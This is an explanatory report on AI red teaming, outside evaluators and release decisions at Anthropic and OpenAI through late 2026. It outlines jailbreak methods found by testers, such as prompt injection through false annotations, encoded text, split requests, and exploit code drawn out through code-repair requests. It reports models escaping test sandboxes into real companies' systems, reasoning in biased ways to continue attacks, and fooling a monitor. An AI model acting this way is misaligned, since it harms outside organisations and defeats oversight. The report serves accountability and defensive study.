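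The company said it had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could launch "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, while the final classifier design described by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a session can contain many requests and the newer safeguards also cover hacking. Even so, they suggest that ordinary users meet a filter much more often when the subject is computer security, where a student, an engineer or a thief may ask the same question.

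The split remained in place after an early setback, when US export controls took Fable 5 out of use until Anthropic added a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the offending technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

Anthropic's framework now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. For the next version, in September, the company judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it kept its existing biology safeguards, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For hacking, it chose a wider safety margin, which meant blocking more harmless uses.

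Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again explains the split by saying that strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Access to Mythos is now broader, because organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for it through two verification programmes. So for these customers, Anthropic relies more on checking who they are than on blocking what they ask.

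The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific projects. One project involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. The system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contains results that point in different directions:

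- Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of 16 participants in each project, 13 and 14 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often cited research that was only loosely relevant, and it overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were.

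If the teams worked for 16 hours (two working days), the graders' estimate means that Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. On the same assumption, Opus 5.5 made its users 4.2 times as fast, so the speedup grew substantially within a few months. But these figures are based on guesses by graders and participants, not on a comparison with teams that lacked the model, and speed is of limited use if the resulting plan would not work. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to feasibility and to the model's poor judgement than to speed.

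Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major system cards, agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2 but criticizes the method used to decide this. He says Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers are somewhat higher than last time, and decides whether that is enough, which makes such threshold decisions "a function of vibes." He wants to know what number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that this approach would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

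Mowshowitz disagrees outright with a second decision. Anthropic judged that the model had not triggered a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2, although the independent evaluator METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He accepts the first decision and rejects this one, but finds the reasoning behind both equally loose. If nobody outside the company can predict a rule's outcome from the test results, the rule is more like an expert opinion. Expert opinions can be good, and Mowshowitz thinks most of Anthropic's have been, but they are harder to check.

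### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

In a November 30 essay announcing several delays, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had also delayed full use of a frontier model by its own staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

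*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a separate decision by Anthropic to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this delay. News reports partly merged the two decisions, but only the pause on release follows from a stated test result. Testing showed that the filters were too weak, so Anthropic is holding back the models that need them until the filters improve.

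In April, Mythos Preview had abilities for which Anthropic did not yet have suitable safeguards. By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 with such safeguards but had concluded that they would not be enough for later models. The restriction on staff use is also new among these cases, and it addresses a danger that Project Glasswing did not.

In the quoted statement, Amodei does not specify the standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it. Without that information, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the pause ended because the classifiers became good enough or because a competitor released something better.

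The announcement may also have hurt Anthropic financially less than a delay normally would. The company had gone public on November 19, after raising $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, and that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's allies. A company can gain from saying that its next product is too powerful to sell yet. But a rise in the share price does not show why Amodei made the decision, and a listed company that invented a delay would risk investor lawsuits.

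Amodei wants the law to require such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and limits on the pace of development. One measure would work like a safety framework enforced by government, blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. According to CyberScoop, he prefers such pauses to a cap on computing power because a developer could end a pause by making its technology safer, and he suggested that legislation could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. Officials would then face the problem that Mowshowitz describes, and would have to set the numerical threshold in advance.

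### What a collection of published cases can prove

All these accounts come from companies describing their own decisions, and companies choose which ones to describe. If a company is more willing to write about warnings it acted on than about those it ignored, its published cases will overstate how often findings change releases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer receives 100 serious findings and changes a release because of 20 of them. It publishes 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 that it set aside. The finding changed the release in 69 per cent of the 26 published cases, compared with 20 per cent of all 100.

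OpenAI published its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update after millions of people had seen the problem. If the flaw had been subtler, the doubts might have stayed inside the company.

No one can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. Criminals with access to Mythos Preview might have used it to break into hospitals in April, or might have found it no more useful than the tools they already had. The release of GPT-4o comes closest to a test, because OpenAI overruled a warning and the harm then appeared. Withholding a model produces no such evidence, because if nothing bad happens, supporters can credit the decision and critics can say the danger was exaggerated.

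Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of caution than statements, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have spent less. The Mythos Preview decision is therefore stronger evidence than the Opus 4 one, because Anthropic kept its most capable model from nearly all paying customers for two months, whereas retraining Opus 4 also produced a better product. Amodei argues in his essay that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much it gave up, because a company short of computing power might have had to ration a large new model anyway.

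### Red teaming as show

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the best-known criticism of the practice, predates most of these cases. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises that organisations had made public, including those on Bing chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and reviewed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, what they should attack or what should happen afterwards. They concluded that offering it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

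All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because at most four of the six involved a release that a red team could have stopped. The DEF CON event was a public contest with no release depending on it, and DeepMind used Gopher for research and never offered it to the public. The researchers also found the cases by searching for published reports, and they acknowledge that companies may do more privately.

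Their explanation of why a red team might never stop a release has held up better. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend blocking its employer's product, and an external team may recommend blocking it but cannot enforce that. With Opus 4, Apollo, an outside group, recommended against deployment, and Anthropic alone decided what would count as a sufficient fix.

The choice of harms to study also affects how useful findings are for release decisions. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. It is hard to base a release rule on disputed harms, because a manager who wants to launch can always question whether a finding is a harm. That may be one reason the companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons and hacking, and set no threshold for flattery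 like GPT-4o's.

Public reports of red teaming lacked detail in 2024. Only three of the six exercises came with public examples of harmful behaviour, none gave a full account of its costs, and few gave enough detail to tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become a stamp of approval, with companies saying only that they had done it. They wanted every report to cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model had undergone.

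When NIST asked for comments on red teaming, even companies with experience of it wanted a clearer definition and concrete guidance. Amodei argues that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves public oversight, and that one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others because job candidates and customers notice them.

System cards have grown longer. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer passed quickly over the parts that had changed little since earlier cards, and most readers will skip far more. But the added detail lets readers argue about a particular decision, as Mowshowitz does about the autonomy threshold, which nobody could have done with the reports of 2023.

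System cards written at this length and speed contain errors. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after the launch of Fable 5, it corrected charts in three sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Those labels mattered because the whole release decision rested on the difference between two forms of one model. To its credit, Anthropic listed the corrections openly, but it had made the release decision before outside readers could find any mistakes.

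Although reports have grown longer, each company still chooses its own tests, thresholds and level of detail, so readers can compare a developer's new model with its old one more easily than with a competitor's. Feffer and colleagues listed questions for red teams to answer before they start, including what the threshold of acceptable risk is. If, before testing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had published the feasibility score or time saving that would have counted as CB-2, Mowshowitz could have checked the decision against the results instead of judging whether it felt right.

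## Tests by governments and outside evaluators

Readers of a system card have to trust the developer to run the right tests and judge the results fairly. Outside testers reduce this dependence because they have no model to sell. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason for using them. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money.

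Governments also know things that companies don't, particularly about how spies and well-funded attackers work. But developers in the United States can still decline a government test, including under Executive Order 14409. In *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, Hale (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for a voluntary review while the White House pressed Meta to join.

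### From the public product to a desk in the office

Anyone can test a released product, but only with the model and its safeguards together. Early access to the model alone is more useful. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 those teams examined subjects such as scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release through a programming interface, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

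Government testers have had access to model versions without safeguards, the internal rules that the safeguards enforce, and the scores that a classifier gives to each attempt. An attacker who sees that a blocked request scored slightly lower than the last one can tell that the change helped. The hours a government team needed may therefore understate the effort a criminal without this access would need.

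Other outsiders have reviewed a company's documents without testing the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. METR has also sent people to attack the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

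The deepest access resembles an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need it because they have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months, during which it could have acted against the developer. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. And if the model recognises the final test, an outsider who can see earlier versions and training records has other evidence to consider.

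### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of finding.

The testers could get content past early versions of the classifiers by adding false annotations, a form of prompt injection, which Anthropic patched. The testers also got requests through by writing them in cipher or swapping characters, and Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text. Other attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent separately, and some of these attacks were universal jailbreaks. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

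The largest change came from the testers' remaining finding, a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of training its classifiers to spot that one encoding. The following year, Cunningham and colleagues described classifiers that read a question and its answer together, which address a weakness of this kind.

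In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and acted as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

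UK AISI focused on biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's configuration, enforcement and classifiers.

The CAISI case supports combining AI red teaming with ordinary security testing. Testing only the model would have missed the software flaws, and someone who tested only the software might have judged them harmless. It is harder to say how much safer the work made Anthropic's product, because the company gives no success rates from before and after the repairs.

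Both companies describe similar conditions for productive work. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes, versions with particular safeguards turned off, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitor. Anthropic offered models at every level of protection, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger safeguards. It also told testers about known weaknesses and spoke to them daily at critical times. It found that a team which stayed for months discovered more complex flaws than a single evaluation would. The companies have an interest in calling their own cooperation a success, but their conclusions fit the evidence from contests and automated attackers, where attacks that adapt to a target do far better than fixed ones.

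UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

The increase is large enough to matter to an impatient amateur, but seven hours is one working day for an expert. The comparison does not show a trend for the whole industry, because it covers only one pair of models and one type of misuse, and the institute found that safeguards varied greatly between developers and subjects.

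### METR's staff at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports, but has given up the veto it held over the earlier review.

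The first major result, published three weeks later, was the estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

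The team's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement came from an index of Anthropic's own models. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, so readers can't assess it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

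The right to disclose redactions is valuable because, without it, a report from which the company had cut the worst findings would look the same as one by evaluators who had found nothing. Disclosure shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. That is better than having to trust Anthropic's, provided METR is competent and stays independent.

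Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter along with access, EconoTimes reports. Tests are harder to repeat when evaluators have staff-like access, because a second team would need the same access.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16.

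Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training.

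The fourth, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. The team can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

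Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish any results from this pilot about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. The second restriction keeps much of what Apollo considers most important from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company should at least see them.

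Apollo's terms on redactions are similar. According to Apollo's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

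Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

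OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work. He has more doubts about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but it informs the public less than an audit would.

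### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on talking to employees matter more because of a dispute that began five weeks before the announcement. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

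OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

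Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages in question. The two accounts also overlap. A person whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still pass on something that a policy forbids, and the policy could be too unclear for that person to know.

Whichever account is closer to the truth, an OpenAI employee who now has doubts about a model has a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor. Clear written permission would help. Anthropic's agreement with METR for a separate investigation, into accidents during its hacking tests, explicitly permits employees to share confidential information. OpenAI's approved list also gives some employees permission to talk, but it discourages everyone else, including people with bad news who were left off by oversight.

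### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who find flaws in AI models have no agreement with the developer. Developers' terms of service often forbid the attacks that red teaming requires, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may lose the account used to find it or fear a lawsuit under anti-hacking laws.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make a legal promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, they suggested that a university or another independent body could vet applicants, or that developers could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

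The technical promise matters as much as the legal one, because legal protection doesn't help a researcher whose account no longer works. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from that law.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report for flaws found in AI systems. The report would identify the system and its version, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and describe the harm it could cause and whom it would affect. The paper also called for developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws, and for a coordinating centre, like those software security has had for decades, to pass each report to every company affected.

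There is a strong case for sharing attacks with other companies, because attacks that beat a well-protected model often beat weaker ones. But sending a working universal jailbreak to dozens of companies carries some risk of a leak, and some of them may have no way to fix the problem. A coordinator would have to decide which companies get the full method and which get only a warning.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

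Testing can also cause harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of text.

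According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about the setup. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real one. The models ran without the classifiers that protect released products.

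Nobody noticed the incidents at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that the company reviewed. A spot check of 500 random transcripts would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of those six. Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of transcripts from its outside partners' tests, and only after the tests had ended. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as serious.

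### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had been told everything was simulated, and their written reasoning suggested they believed it. The company noted, with some caution, that only its newest model stopped when it realised its target was real.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew much of this analysis because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. For the new assessment, its researchers changed the evidence shown to the models and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence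 was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue its task. It also faulted the models for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

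The newest model had stopped the attack, but that result also came to look less reassuring. When the researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic found no sign that the models hid evidence, coordinated with each other or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But in a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may be a poor guide to what they would do on a real network.

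Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted systems. One of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case even afterwards, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

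On August 4, UK AISI reported a separate accident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, which makes it harder to blame the faulty setup alone.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July, on the day it first found suspicious transcripts, and restarted them only with new protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave the test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the exercise and alerts a person. The company had previously relied mainly on a single layer of protection, the environment's configuration.

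It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close human supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.
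- The instructions state which targets and actions are permitted.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout.

Boundaries should also be written as orders. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false, and a model that discovers this has to guess what else is untrue.

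These rules make tests safer but less realistic. A sealed network with a clear list of permitted targets is less like the places where attackers work, and a model may recognise it more easily as a test. It also cannot show what a model does when its limits are unclear, which is where Mythos 5 failed, so Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. Some evaluations will still need the internet. For those, the company plans to work out with each tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its limits.

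METR is investigating all four of Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. Evaluators with this much access need good security. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is now a more attractive target because it has people working inside two competing developers.

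## What is found after release and how it returns to testing

After a release, a developer hears from customers, other companies and independent hackers, and can watch what people try to do with the model. Most of what it learns leads to small repairs, but some is serious enough to make it withdraw the release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and in June 2026 Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it.

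### Testing Fable 5 before June 9

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated above all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only Fable's safeguards kept those skills from the public. A universal jailbreak would have given every Fable user the abilities of Mythos, as Uren (2026) points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside hackers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak. One partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. On a benchmark where the model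 has to build working exploits for browser flaws, the safeguards were triggered in 407 of 410 runs, though only after 27 turns on average.

UK AISI got further than the bounty participants. At launch, Anthropic wrote that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports, citing the system card, that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. By Anthropic's account, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI seemed to be getting close.

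Anthropic also said at launch that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers before they did much damage.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, had researchers test the new model, Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read their report after Anthropic sent it to her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

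On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took these concerns to senior officials. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, compiles press reports of what followed. Amodei told officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow. On Friday the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

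According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and it got its last answer just before 10 pm.

### The government's case and its critics

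David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and that export controls were a last resort.

A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. Anthropic said that the government did not explain its concern in the order, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. These accounts are partly compatible, since the 90-minute deadline could have come after hours of calls.

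Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but the publication could not establish the reason for their suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The government's best argument, which an official made to Axios, is that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. Amazon reported a bypass two days after the launch that relied on little more than rewording a request. A foreign intelligence service with months to work might get much further, and Fable's safeguards were holding back more dangerous abilities than any competitor's. But the argument depends on jailbreaks that nobody had demonstrated.

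Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They said they used other models with similar abilities every day to defend networks. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks such restrictions may sometimes be justified, said they needed clear rules and consistent standards. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models.

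Uren criticises both sides. He thinks that phone calls from Amazon's chief executive are a poor way to manage a national security risk, and that Anthropic should have agreed to reassess its safeguards when officials asked.

### The retest and the return on July 1

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight other models Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

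This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had tried it on flaws that were already public or that they had planted. A harder test would use the technique on difficult, unknown flaws and compare Fable 5's results with those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from such a comparison.

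Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic appears to have fixed it, but with the drawback she predicted.

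CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, its researchers agree that both are extraordinarily strong.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes, so problems found after one release should be known to the people who test the next model.

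### Failed red teaming or a dispute over severity?

Anthropic's published tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks and on plainly harmful requests, some of them disguised. Amazon's researchers found a different kind of gap, which involved asking a model to repair code. This is such an ordinary request from programmers that no list of known jailbreaks would have included it.

The safeguards failed by Anthropic's own standard. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list includes the automatic generation of exploits, and the model had written one for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic still calls this a borderline case of routine defensive work. Both descriptions can be correct, because an attacker can break in with the same code a programmer uses to check a repair.

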